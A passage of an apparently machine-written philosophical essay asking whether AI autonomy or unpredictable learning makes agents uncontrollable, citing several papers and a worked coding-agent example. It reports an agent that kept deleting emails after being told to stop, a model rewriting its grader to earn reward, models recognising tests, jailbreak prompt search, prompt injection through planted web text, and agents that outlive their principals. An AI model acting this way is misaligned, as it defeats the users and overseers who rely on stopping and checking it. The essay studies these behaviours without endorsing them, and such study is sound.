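This sense of autonomy doesn't specify how the machine came to control itself as it does. To address that, Wheeler draws on Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, who measured autonomy along three dimensions. The first is how far an agent's own experience, rather than its initial programming, has shaped its responses. Two agents built alike but with different histories may react differently to the same situation. The second is how far the agent's mechanisms arise by themselves rather than from an overall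 design. Wheeler illustrates this with Craig Reynolds's simulation of birds, in which each bird keeps some distance from its neighbours, stays fairly close to them and matches their speed. A flock forms and steers around obstacles, although no bird directs it. The third is how far the agent can examine and change its own mechanisms.

Wheeler finds these dimensions useful but incomplete, because the superintelligent machine that people fear would also have to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it as it learned. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig sets a similar standard. According to Dennis's (2020) reply to him, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Totschnig counts an agent as fully autonomous only if it can change its goals, including the final goal that the others serve.

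Engineers usually mean much less by "autonomy". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) requires more, because a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs without help, even though its programmer fixed every step beforehand. It calls a machine autonomous if its course of action depends on conditions it meets while running and needs no human decision at that point. In the paper's example, a trading program buys shares in the best company according to fixed criteria. When two companies tie, one version asks the user, while a more autonomous version picks the older company or chooses at random.

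In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung calls a system minimally autonomous if it can start acting by itself. A cat meets this condition, but a television does not, because somebody has to switch it on. Dung calls a system highly autonomous if it also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines autonomy by authority instead of ability. A mandate is a record of what an agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. An agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, regardless of who owns it or where its goals came from. By this test, most self-driving cars are not autonomous, because the owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, because it plays on nobody's behalf.

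### From "is not controlled" to "cannot be controlled"

The argument seems to work because "autonomous" changes its meaning between the premises. The third premise is true in the sense used by Feng and colleagues, because many agents work for hours without their users. But the second premise is false in that sense, because a dishwasher runs without its owner's involvement and the owner can still open the door and stop it. The second premise is more plausible if governing oneself means choosing one's own final goals and answering to nobody, but few people would accept the third premise in that sense.

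Some definitions make this change hard to notice. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which reports experiments on how people assign causes, uses a notion of self-directedness that covers both freedom from outside control and generating one's own goals. Either can exist without the other. A prisoner may have her own goals but very little freedom from outside control, while a robot vacuum cleaner in an empty house has that freedom but only the goals its manufacturer gave it.

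Even if "autonomous" keeps one meaning throughout, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means "not under anyone's control", then whatever is autonomous is necessarily uncontrolled, but that doesn't mean it can't be controlled. Similarly, bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but they can marry, and they stop being bachelors when they do.

Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, makes the gap visible. Let A stand for "the agent is autonomous", C for "someone controls the agent", ¬ for "not" and □ for "necessarily". The argument has these premises:

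□(A → ¬C)
A

These premises entail ¬C, which means that nobody controls the agent now. The argument needs □¬C, which means that nobody could control it under any circumstances. That conclusion would require the stronger premise □A, that the agent could not be anything other than autonomous. Feng and colleagues give good reason to doubt □A, because they treat autonomy as a setting that people can change. They describe one agent that developers could run at any of five levels of autonomy with the same model, tools and surroundings.

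A defender might reply that a bachelor marries only if he agrees, and that an autonomous agent might also have to agree before anyone could control it. That could be true of some agents. But whether an agent would resist control, and whether it would succeed, depends on its goals and powers, which the word "autonomous" doesn't specify.

A defender could also define the kind of system under discussion as autonomous. Bringing such a system under control would then turn it into another kind of system, just as making an artillery shell steerable turns it into a guided missile. This makes the loss of control a matter of principle, but it matters little in practice, because people who regain control of an agent will not mind that it no longer counts as autonomous.

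### Controlling things that govern themselves

The second premise is false even in politics, where the idea of self-government comes from. Northern Ireland had its own parliament and government for about fifty years and governed itself in most domestic matters. Britain still had the last word, and the British government suspended that parliament in 1972. Two parties cannot both have the last word, but a thing can govern itself without having it.

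Self-government also comes in degrees. Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, borrows a definition from international relations, in which a nation's autonomy is the extent to which it controls what happens within its own borders. No nation has complete autonomy, because other countries affect its costs and its access to resources, and people abroad influence people at home. Feng and colleagues divide the autonomy of agents into five levels according to what is left for the user to do:

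| Level | Role of the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan and direct the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the planning and the tasks, and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Pause the agent and request changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Resolve obstacles, and approve or reject important actions |
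| 5 | Observer | Read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues call a level 5 agent fully autonomous. Its user cannot direct or correct it but can still stop it, so even full autonomy, in their sense, removes only part of the user's control.

More autonomy can bring more human control. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined subtasks alone. To reach level 3, it must also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human. An agent that does this reliably is more autonomous on this scale and easier to supervise than one that doesn't.

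Autonomy in one domain does not imply autonomy in another. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that processes many calculations in the background without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool. It is highly autonomous in their sense but can do very little to anyone.

People often get what they want by relying on someone else's self-control. Nyholm's *A new control problem* (2022) distinguishes direct from indirect control. A driver controls a car directly by turning the wheel, and a passenger with a willing chauffeur controls it indirectly by saying where to go, while the chauffeur governs his own hands, eyes and judgement. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the passenger sets a goal and reliably achieves it, but only because the chauffeur controls himself well.

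Indirect control need not depend on willingness. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Wheeler argues that one can sometimes control a self-controlling thing by controlling the outside factors it responds to. A hot lamp beside a thermostat makes the rest of a heated house colder because the thermostat, working normally, turns the heating down. Shops do something similar when they lower a price and customers decide for themselves to buy.

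To steer a thing in this way, a person must know how it will respond and be able to arrange its circumstances. People only partly know how trained networks will respond. Anyone who meets both conditions can steer the agent, including a stranger who puts text that looks like an order on a web page the agent will read. Ferreira therefore counts text as a command only if it comes from an authenticated source with authority over the agent, and treats everything else as evidence about the situation. Dennett's point refutes the second premise, but an agent that outsiders can steer may still be out of its user's control.

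A thing can also control itself without controlling everything that affects it. In another example that Wheeler takes from Dennett, a footballer who cannot control the wind uses it to bend a free kick into the goal. It can even be rational to give up control on purpose, as tennis players do when they spin a racquet to decide who serves. An agent could in principle accept an off-switch similarly, as a limit it has reason to want.

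Nyholm lists five aspects of control: whether a thing follows a person's wishes, how well they understand it, whether they can monitor it, how precisely and easily they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. Each is a matter of degree, and different people may have different ones. For example, a user may be able to stop an agent that only its developer can retrain and that neither fully understands. Nyholm's main concern is that complete control over a humanlike robot may be morally suspect, because it is wrong for one person to want complete control over another. That concern makes sense only if people can control autonomous beings, since nobody needs a moral rule against something impossible by definition.

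### Mandates and off-switches

The right to give an agent its task and the power to switch it off may belong to different people. Ferreira's example is a vendor that runs an agent for a customer. The customer holds the mandate and can revoke it, which ends the agent's authority to act on the customer's behalf. The vendor can shut the agent down. Ferreira requires every agent, even one without a mandate, to have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down. An agent can therefore be autonomous in Ferreira's sense even though its owner can shut it down.

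People can also lose control of an agent that is not autonomous by Ferreira's definitions. When Summer Yue ordered her agent to stop, she withdrew its authority to touch her inbox, but it kept deleting emails. Under those definitions, it had always been a delegated agent. A mandate defines what an agent may do, but people need other means to keep it within those limits.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that keep running after their principal, the person they act for, dies or loses the access keys. Nobody is then left to notice or correct changes in their behaviour. Markets, social platforms and hostile trading partners can keep shaping that behaviour until it no longer fits the objective the principal wrote. The paper calls such agents "feralized".

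The scenario is speculative, but it shows how an agent might become autonomous in Ferreira's sense through neglect, without any change in its abilities. Such an agent is uncontrolled, but it is uncontrollable only if nobody who found it could stop it. The company whose computers it runs on could probably stop it.

### The reply that such agents are not fully autonomous

A defender of the argument can answer that none of these agents is really autonomous. If an owner can switch an agent off, or a user can revoke its task, it acts only as long as they let it. On this view, a fully autonomous agent is one that nobody can direct, correct or stop.

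This reply repairs the logic. Since the definition now includes being uncontrollable, the argument no longer depends on inferring "cannot be controlled" from "is not controlled". But the third premise now means that nobody can direct, correct or stop deep-learning agents, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Nobody can establish that from the meaning of a word, so whether any present system is fully autonomous becomes an empirical question that requires examining the agents.

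No current AI agent appears to be fully autonomous. *Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey of definitions and tests, describes the highest level of autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control, and reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. *Agents of Chaos* puts the agents it studied at about level 2 on Mirsky's scale because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. Chai and Railton note in the July 2026 update of their paper that humans still set most of the goals that AI agents pursue.

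*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines agents that could pay for their own operation and extend it without human involvement, which it describes as a near-term possibility, although technical barriers remain. Such an agent would be harder to stop by cutting off its funds. But it would still depend on computers that other people own, so financial independence alone would not make it uncontrollable.

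Common tests of autonomy do not show whether it excludes control. According to *Defining AI Agents*, most of them rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs tasks. Feng and colleagues propose a different test. Evaluators first run the agent without help. If it falls short of a chosen score, they repeat the test with increasing user involvement until it reaches that score, and the help it needed determines its level of autonomy. This measures how much the agent depends on its user, but not how well the user can stop it. An agent at any level may obey a command to stop or ignore it.

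An agent with full autonomy in Totschnig's sense, meaning one that chose its own final goal, could still run on a computer that somebody can unplug. Totschnig claims that people cannot make a highly intelligent machine safe by giving it the right goal, because it would adopt or drop goals according to values that people may not control. Dennis answers that designers might be able to impose those values. If they could, and could specify human values accurately, a machine might be fully autonomous and still friendly to people.

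Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. A machine could always pursue the good of humanity and, to that end, make paper clips until there are enough, then turn to something more useful. Its final goal would never change, but many people would call it fully autonomous. Totschnig and Dennis cannot settle their disagreement by definition, because it depends on how future machines will acquire and keep their values. A machine's friendliness would not give humans control over it, as the example of the car that drove its passenger to the gym shows.

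### Autonomy as acting for reasons

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) also start from the word "autonomy" but reach almost the opposite conclusion. They think people fear autonomous machines because they confuse autonomy with independence from human control. They argue that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical.

Hooker and Kim's argument draws on Immanuel Kant. In their account, an autonomous action is behaviour that the agent's own reasons can explain. A hiccup has causes, but nobody hiccups for a reason, so it is not an action. Incoherent reasons cannot explain behaviour, and Hooker and Kim regard ethical principles as conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent. They conclude that unethical behaviour is never autonomous action.

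Their main principle concerns what would happen if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer achieve its purpose, so convenience defeats itself as a reason for lying. When office workers in Amsterdam told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was, their purpose was to avoid giving the family away. They could still achieve that purpose if everyone with the same reason lied and the police stopped believing them, so the principle permits the lie.

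If Hooker and Kim are right, an autonomous agent is subject to laws that its own reasoning imposes. But those laws protect people only from machines that meet Hooker and Kim's definition of autonomy. Their definition would class a machine that deceived its users for convenience as independent rather than truly autonomous, which would not prevent the deception. Hooker and Kim accept that independent machines can be dangerous and want designers to make sure that such machines are also truly autonomous.

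That is a demanding requirement for deep learning. Hooker and Kim point out that a neural network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. The system would also have to supply reasons that explain its actions and check whether those reasons are coherent. Language models can easily write reasons, but what Yue's agent wrote about its disobedience was poor evidence of what had caused it. Coherence also probably doesn't exclude every wrong, since a fanatic who would accept the same cruel treatment for himself seems consistent.

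An ethical machine would also not always be obedient. Hooker and Kim hold that coercion does not violate anyone's autonomy if it prevents only unethical behaviour. A robot may therefore grab its owner's arm to stop a theft, but it may not lock the owner in a closet to prevent tax evasion, because that would prevent ethical actions too. If machines can be autonomous agents, then by the same principle people may stop a machine that is about to do wrong without violating its autonomy.

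### Whether talk of machine autonomy misleads

Johnson and Verdicchio reject the third premise as the public understands it. They argue that AI researchers use "autonomy" as a metaphor for various kinds of computation, but that other people take it to mean something like human freedom. Those people then imagine a machine with its own interests that no programming can restrain. A more accurate description would be a machine that can reach a goal without a programmer having specified its whole course of action.

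Such a machine can be hard to predict, but Johnson and Verdicchio think this is mostly because people do not know what input it has received. An owner who cannot find a garden-watering robot may guess that it is in a neighbour's garden without knowing which one. The robot's program and parts still limit what it can do. A robot vacuum cleaner may take an unexpected route across the floor, but it will not climb the walls. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot learned racial slurs from users but did not learn to use internet banking.

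These limits are real, but much wider for current agents. A vacuum cleaner can do only what its wheels and brush allow, whereas an agent that can run commands on a computer can write and run new programs, so its designers cannot list everything it might do. The limits that remain, such as which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet, depend on the permissions people give it. Johnson and Verdicchio also hold that an act such as pulling a trigger requires an instruction in the machine's software, which a programmer may have written or the machine may have learned. A learned instruction may be spread over billions of weights, where nobody can read it.

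They make a stronger argument about what they call sociotechnical blindness, the habit of overlooking the people who design, launch, monitor and maintain a system. A military drone may select targets by itself, but people decide when to launch it and whether to call it back. Likewise, when an agent runs without supervision, somebody has decided to let it.

Bryson goes further and calls the idea of robots that determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". Bryson describes a commercial language model as a base derived from human culture, with added restrictions and a memory for each user, and considers it "by no means autonomous". In a pilot study Bryson reports, participants who were given more insight into how a humanoid robot worked understood it better and perceived it as less autonomous. The study was small, but it suggests that some of a robot's apparent autonomy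 comes from people not seeing how it works. Bryson's political concern is that companies can use talk of independent machines to blur their own accountability.

If Bryson is right, the argument from autonomy fails because its third premise is false. But people can lose control of things that are not autonomous, so showing that machine autonomy is a myth would not settle whether people can control AI. A gunner cannot redirect an artillery shell after firing it, though the shell is not autonomous in any interesting sense. A computer virus has no goals of its own, yet its author may be unable to stop it after releasing it.

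### Wheeler's dilemma

The dilemma Wheeler saw in the Tempe crash remains even without the definitional argument. Withholding control from a machine defeats its purpose, but ceding control brings the risk. He finds the same difficulty in surgery. A robot surgeon may one day move more accurately than a human and use more patient data, which would be a reason to let it operate, but a patient it harmed would want to know who was responsible.

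Losing control is more serious with autonomous weapons, which the US Department of Defense defines as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Critics object that such weapons cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians and that nobody may be accountable for unlawful killings. Wheeler adds that people may have no real choice in this version of the dilemma, because society may be unable to stop armed forces from handing over control.

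The dilemma is less severe when a task contains many small decisions and a few important ones. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour, and its user needs 15 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take 50 minutes of every hour, which leaves little reason to have the agent. If only four of the actions could do serious harm, checking those would take one minute. Level 4 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues works roughly this way.

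Someone must then decide which actions are important, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may find this hard. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not do it reliably. Programmers can instead write a fixed list into the surrounding code, but the list won't cover dangers that nobody foresaw. Users may also approve requests without reading them. And the solution fails when an important decision must be made too quickly to ask a person, as when a car is about to hit someone.

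Wheeler ends by tentatively suggesting that something close to full autonomy may be part of the answer for cars and weapons, because a machine would need it to understand how its actions affect sentient beings and revise its plans accordingly. He adds that these plans would have to rest on a demonstrable understanding of humankind and empathy for it. But people who relied on such a machine would be trusting its judgement instead of trying to control it, and they would have to be sure of its values before they gave up the means to correct them.

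### One coding agent in every sense

A programmer at an online shop that charges some customers twice might ask a coding agent one evening to find and fix the fault. The agent works through the night on a copy of the shop's software, making changes, running tests and trying again when they fail. The programmer must approve the result before it reaches the real shop, and both the shop and the agent's supplier can stop the agent.

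| Sense of "autonomous" | Is the coding agent autonomous? | What follows about control |
|---|---|---|
| Controls itself (Wheeler) | Yes, within the task, since it uses test results to correct its work | The programmer can steer it through the task and the tests |
| Shaped by experience, self-generated, self-modifying (Boden) | Partly: training formed its mechanisms, but it cannot change its own weights | Its behaviour is harder to foresee, but people can still stop it |
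| Starts by itself and relies on learning (Dung) | No, because it waits for a task, although it has learned a great deal | The programmer controls when it starts, but not necessarily when it stops |
| Works without user involvement (Feng and colleagues) | Largely, at about level 4 | The programmer gives up the small decisions and keeps the approval |
| Settles its course of action while running (Johnson and Verdicchio) | Yes | Nobody knows every step in advance, but its tools and permissions limit the steps |
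| Can change its final goal (Totschnig) | No, as far as anyone can tell | If it could, the assigned task might not bind it, but it could still be switched off |
| Has no mandate (Ferreira) | No, because it acts for the programmer | The programmer may revoke the task, but this does not guarantee that the agent stops |
| Acts on coherent reasons (Hooker and Kim) | No, unless it can supply reasons that explain its actions | If it were, it would act ethically, which might include refusing an order |
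| Determines its own behaviour (Bryson) | No, it is a company's product | People remain accountable, whether or not they can stop it |
| Nobody can direct, correct or stop it (the defender's reply) | No | If it were, nobody could control it, by definition |

Small changes to the case affect some rows but not others. If the shop drops the approval step, the agent rises to level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but it gains no new abilities and no goals of its own. If the shop closes and the agent keeps running every night because nobody cancelled it, it may become autonomous in Ferreira's sense, but the supplier can still shut it down. The last row would change only if the agent kept running after the shop, the supplier and everyone else with access to the computers had tried to stop it.

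## Whether unpredictable learning makes control impossible

A programmer who leaves a coding agent working overnight does not know which steps it will take. Unlike the argument from the meaning of "autonomous", Matthias's argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from this ignorance. He argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict what those machines will do, and therefore lack the control that would make them responsible for the results.

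### Matthias's argument

Matthias describes an office tower whose lifts run on a program that learns from traffic by trial and error. If a conference occupies the 34th floor for a week, the program can learn to leave idle lifts waiting there and change back afterwards. It might also make an executive wait half an hour and miss a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average waiting time will eventually approach the lowest possible value. But the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, because the program had changed its own settings since the lifts were installed.

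The general argument mixes claims about control with claims about blame:

| Step | Claim | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives | Blame |
| 2 | An operating manual passes control from maker to operator by specifying how the machine will behave | Control |
| 3 | A learning machine changes its rules during use, so no manual can specify its behaviour and nobody can predict it | Prediction |
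| 4 | Neither maker nor operator therefore has enough control over what it does | Control |
| 5 | For some of its actions, nobody can justly take the blame | Blame |

A legislature could close the gap in step 5 by making manufacturers pay for all damage, foreseeable or not, but this would not give anyone more control over the lifts. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, even if it did not control the particular wait. Whether people must lose control depends on whether step 4 follows from step 3.

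Matthias claims only a partial loss of control, which grows as programming techniques change. Programmers can inspect and correct every statement in an ordinary program, but nobody can look up what a neural network has learned or, more importantly for Matthias, what it has not learned. A program that keeps learning while in use has to make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. An agent may also operate so far from its maker that the maker learns of a fault only much later.

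Current language models differ from the lift program in that their weights normally stay fixed while they run. But an agent's surroundings still shape its behaviour by adding to the record the model works from, and nobody knows beforehand what they will add.

### What training leaves open

Trained networks are also hard to predict because they may categorize things differently from people. The altered car pictures that Wheeler described are adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. They suggest that the network relied on features people ignore. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) lists mismatches between learned representations and human concepts among the main obstacles to understanding networks.

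*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) recounts how adversarial examples later inspired an automatic search for "jailbreak" prompts, which make a language model produce material that its developers trained it to refuse. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. However, the time its testers needed to find a general bypass had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

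Training also rewards behaviour without determining which goal the network learns. Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot only in rooms where the dirt lies under tables. The robot may have learned to remove dirt or to sweep under tables, and its scores will be the same either way until it is tested in a room with dirt elsewhere.

The score may be a poor measure of what people want. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, describes a video recommender trained to maximise viewing time. A user who watches until three in the morning raises the score but loses sleep. Crook thinks people are badly prepared for such systems. The systems learn quickly and pursue their objective effectively, but they have no body and act only when prompted, so they lack the signs by which people recognise an agent.

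A network's behaviour can also change during training as different strategies begin to earn more reward. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a coding experiment in which a model could rewrite the program that graded it. Its first attempts failed, so it turned to solving the tasks. It went back to rewriting the grader once that earned more reward than getting better at the tasks. Someone who watched only the middle of training would have seen a model solving the tasks as intended.

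A rule stated in words leaves the same difficulty, because the machine has to interpret it. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, sees only three possibilities. Programmers can fix the meaning of the words rigidly, allow a set amount of flexibility, or let the machine learn how flexible to be. A machine with a rigid rule against causing severe distress might stop parents from sending misbehaving children to their rooms. If the machine learns how flexible to be, people again have to ask what it has learned.

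### Two rules that fit the same tests

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan (2025) argues that testing cannot show whether a model will behave according to human goals. Chess has more possibilities than the universe has atoms, and people can put a language model into far more situations than that, so researchers can test only a tiny share of them. No safety test has shown how a model behaves when it actually has power over humanity, because no model has had that power.

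Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has now passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one. Arvan concludes that researchers can never reliably establish that a model is aligned.

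This is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule "green", but also fits "green until some future date, then blue". The same reasoning applies to bridges, brakes and friends, yet people still have good reason to rely on some of them. To doubt a particular bridge, an engineer needs a reason to think it will fail, beyond the fact that its failure is consistent with the past.

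There is sometimes reason to distrust tests of language models. Arvan points out that models can recognise tests and give the answers that testers are likely to want. If a model's input reveals whether it is being tested, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. This narrower claim does not depend on there being infinitely many rules, and researchers can address the problem, for example by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

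Researchers could also, in principle, detect a difference between the two rules. If a model with fixed weights will lie after a certain date, something in those weights must already cause it to. The weights are finite and the model's developers have all of them, so the obstacle is that people are poor at interpreting them.

Arvan's argument would also undermine his own remedy. He thinks people can make AI behave adequately only in the way they make each other behave, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But every past success of deterrence also fits the rule "deterrence works until next year". If experience can justify trusting the police, it can justify some trust in tests of AI. In proposing this remedy, Arvan also accepts that people can restrain a system without knowing what it has learned, which is a form of control.

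### Controlling what nobody can predict

A programmer who cannot predict a chess program's next move can still switch the program off, and can predict that a strong program will usually win.

Amo Alonso and Pavone make a similar point about engineering. Engineers did not make jet engines safe by working out everything that happens inside them. They measured a few important quantities while the engine ran and corrected them when they went wrong. In a simple model of this, x is a machine's distance from where people want it, u is a correction, and d is a disturbance that nobody can predict:

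x(next) = x + u + d

Suppose that d can take any value between −1 and 1 at each step. If nobody corrects the machine, it may be 100 units off after 100 steps. If an operator measures x at every step and sets u to −x, the equation reduces to x(next) = d, so the machine is never more than 1 unit off, even though the operator can never predict its exact next position. Control in this example requires a limit on the size of the disturbance and corrections strong enough to match it, but it doesn't require predicting the disturbance.

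Step 4 of Matthias's argument therefore does not follow from step 3. Matthias considers the reply that people can predict learning machines statistically, for example that 97 percent of lifts operate within 1 percent of their optimum. He answers that such a figure does not rule out errors and so does not settle who is responsible. This is a fair point about blame, because the executive wants to know who is to blame for one particular wait. But if control means reliably achieving a goal, as Chin and colleagues define it, a statistic like this is good evidence that the building's owner controls the lift service as a whole, even without controlling every trip.

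### When the inference holds

The same equation also shows when unpredictability does defeat control. If the operator can measure and correct the machine only at every twentieth step, the machine can drift 20 units off between corrections. If there is a cliff 10 units away, the machine may go over it before the next measurement. And if the instrument reads zero wherever the machine is, the operator will never correct anything. Control fails when a machine acts too fast for its operator, does damage that nobody can undo, or hides the information the operator needs to correct it.

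In Matthias's example of a Mars vehicle, the operator cannot react quickly enough to prevent damage. Radio signals take about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so the operator's response to what the camera shows arrives about 40 minutes late. A vehicle moving at 1 centimetre per second covers about 24 metres in that time, far enough to fall into a hole. The operator can regain control by sending it forward a metre at a time and waiting, but the vehicle will then spend most of the day standing still. If it has to keep moving, it must choose its own route, and nobody on Earth can correct a bad choice in time.

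Another of Matthias's cases, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist, is difficult because its errors are hidden. Its designers made it err on the side of reporting cancer, so some healthy patients receive a frightening diagnosis that nobody on the spot can check. Matthias argues that if an expert could review every result, nobody would need the machine. But the clinic could send only the positive results to a distant pathologist, who would catch the false alarms as long as patients could wait for the answer.

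Loss of control is therefore unavoidable in principle when a machine necessarily acts too fast or too irreversibly for anyone to correct it, as Wiener feared, or necessarily hides important information. Whether an agent has any of these traits depends partly on the tools and permissions people give it. Concealment is the hardest to remedy, because even delaying an email agent's deletions by a day helps only if someone notices the problem within that day.

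### How far people can steer language models

Researchers have begun to measure control over language models. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) adapted the definition of controllability from control theory. Under its definition, a model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce that sentence within a limited number of steps.

Bhargava and colleagues tested a simpler case on three early models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took short passages from Wikipedia and chose a target token (a word or piece of a word) for the model to produce next. A search program then looked for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make the model produce the target. It succeeded over 97 percent of the time when the target was the token that came next in the original text, and at least 85 percent of the time when it was one of the model's 75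 most likely next tokens. With Falcon-7b, it succeeded about 46 percent of the time for targets picked at random from the whole vocabulary. Adding as few as four tokens could sometimes make one of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

These figures are minimums, because the search may have missed prompts that would have worked. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much a prompt can correct the output of the attention layer, the network component that combines information from different positions in the text. If the existing text pushes that output too far from the target, no prompt of a given length can correct it. The limit rises in proportion to the number of added tokens, so longer prompts can correct larger deviations.

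Users rarely run a search program, however. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary requests. They asked three small models for stories at a given level of formality on a scale from 0 to 1, measured the results with a separate program, and told the models how far off they were. Each conversation lasted five turns. A level of formality counted as controllable if a model could get within 0.1 of it from at least 90 percent of opening lines.

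None of the three models could reach the full range without examples. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot, even though the feedback included the target and their last score. Larger models did better, but even a version of Qwen with 14 billion weights missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random choices. Control also varied with the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing text of a requested length, while the best image generator had a typical error of 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20.

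To derive the guarantee behind these results, Cheng and colleagues divide the scale into N ranges and ignore any that a sampled conversation would reach with probability below p. The chance that m samples all miss a given remaining range is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance that they miss at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With ten ranges and p at 5 percent, 104 samples bring this chance below 5 percent. A range that never appears in the samples is therefore very probably rare, but it may still be reachable. The guarantee also holds only for the chosen kinds of prompts and openings.

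The two studies can both be right because Bhargava and colleagues looked for any prompt that worked, however odd, while Cheng and colleagues looked at what people get by asking. An input that would steer the model may exist even if the user cannot find it. Bhargava and colleagues' result matters more for an attacker with a search program and plenty of time.

A model may do what a user asks and still change things the user wanted to keep. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite 64 texts toward 32 goals each. The goals concerned reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers measured error as the distance between the requested and the actual result. If a user asks for a text to be 0.3 harder to read, and the model does this but also makes it 0.4 more formal,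 the error is 0.4 and all of it is a side effect.

Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the levels at random. Rewording the prompts did not help. Generating many versions and keeping the best one helped, but it took considerable computation. Further training also reduced the error, but side effects remained. These models are now well behind the best, so the figures are poor evidence of how steerable current models are. They do show that a model can follow an instruction in one respect while missing it in others.

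Engineers can also change a model's internal numbers directly. In the method that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, a sensor turns these numbers into a reading for some feature, such as negative sentiment. If the reading passes a limit, a controller makes the smallest change to the numbers that brings the reading back to the limit. Suppose the internal numbers are (2, 1) and the sensor weights them by 3 and 4, which gives a reading of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If the limit is 5, the controller adds (−0.6, −0.8), which changes the numbers to (1.4, 0.2) and the reading to 5.

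In tests on Llama-3-8B, this method made the text less negative while keeping it natural, and it slowed a simulated robot without reducing its success. But it works only for features that engineers have thought of and can measure, and a correction may disturb something else. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) therefore proposes checking steered models for losses in language quality, general ability, and safety and reliability. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider an agent's interactions with the outside world the hardest level to govern, because a controller there has access only to the agent's actions and cannot read or set the state of the world around it. They want controls at that level to be the last line of defence.

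### Reading the network

Sensors of this kind depend on interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside networks. Some of its methods only find correlations, while others test causes, for example by copying internal values from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. If such methods worked well enough, Matthias's claim that nobody can look up what a network has learned would no longer hold.

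According to *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, methods that test causes can reveal deceptive reasoning that tests of behaviour may miss, but they are hard to scale up. The AI company Anthropic has isolated millions of concepts inside one language model and described this as mapping the model's mind. Arvan denies that Anthropic mapped the model's mind, because researchers can check their interpretation in only a tiny share of the situations the model may face. That objection counts against complete knowledge of a model, but a partial map can still help with a particular question, such as whether the model treats tests differently from real use.

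Oversight may also become harder as models improve. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) examined how people might lose the ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. They drew on 25 interviews with experts, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, where they work. They describe how future advances in AI could weaken oversight and do not measure current models.

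Even a complete map of a model's internal workings would not make its behaviour easy to foresee, just as someone may know what every lever in a signal box does and still be unable to foresee tomorrow's traffic. Overseers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but that text does not necessarily show what caused the answer. For now, Matthias's claim is too strong in principle, but close to the truth for anyone supervising a large model in use.

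### Governing by experiment

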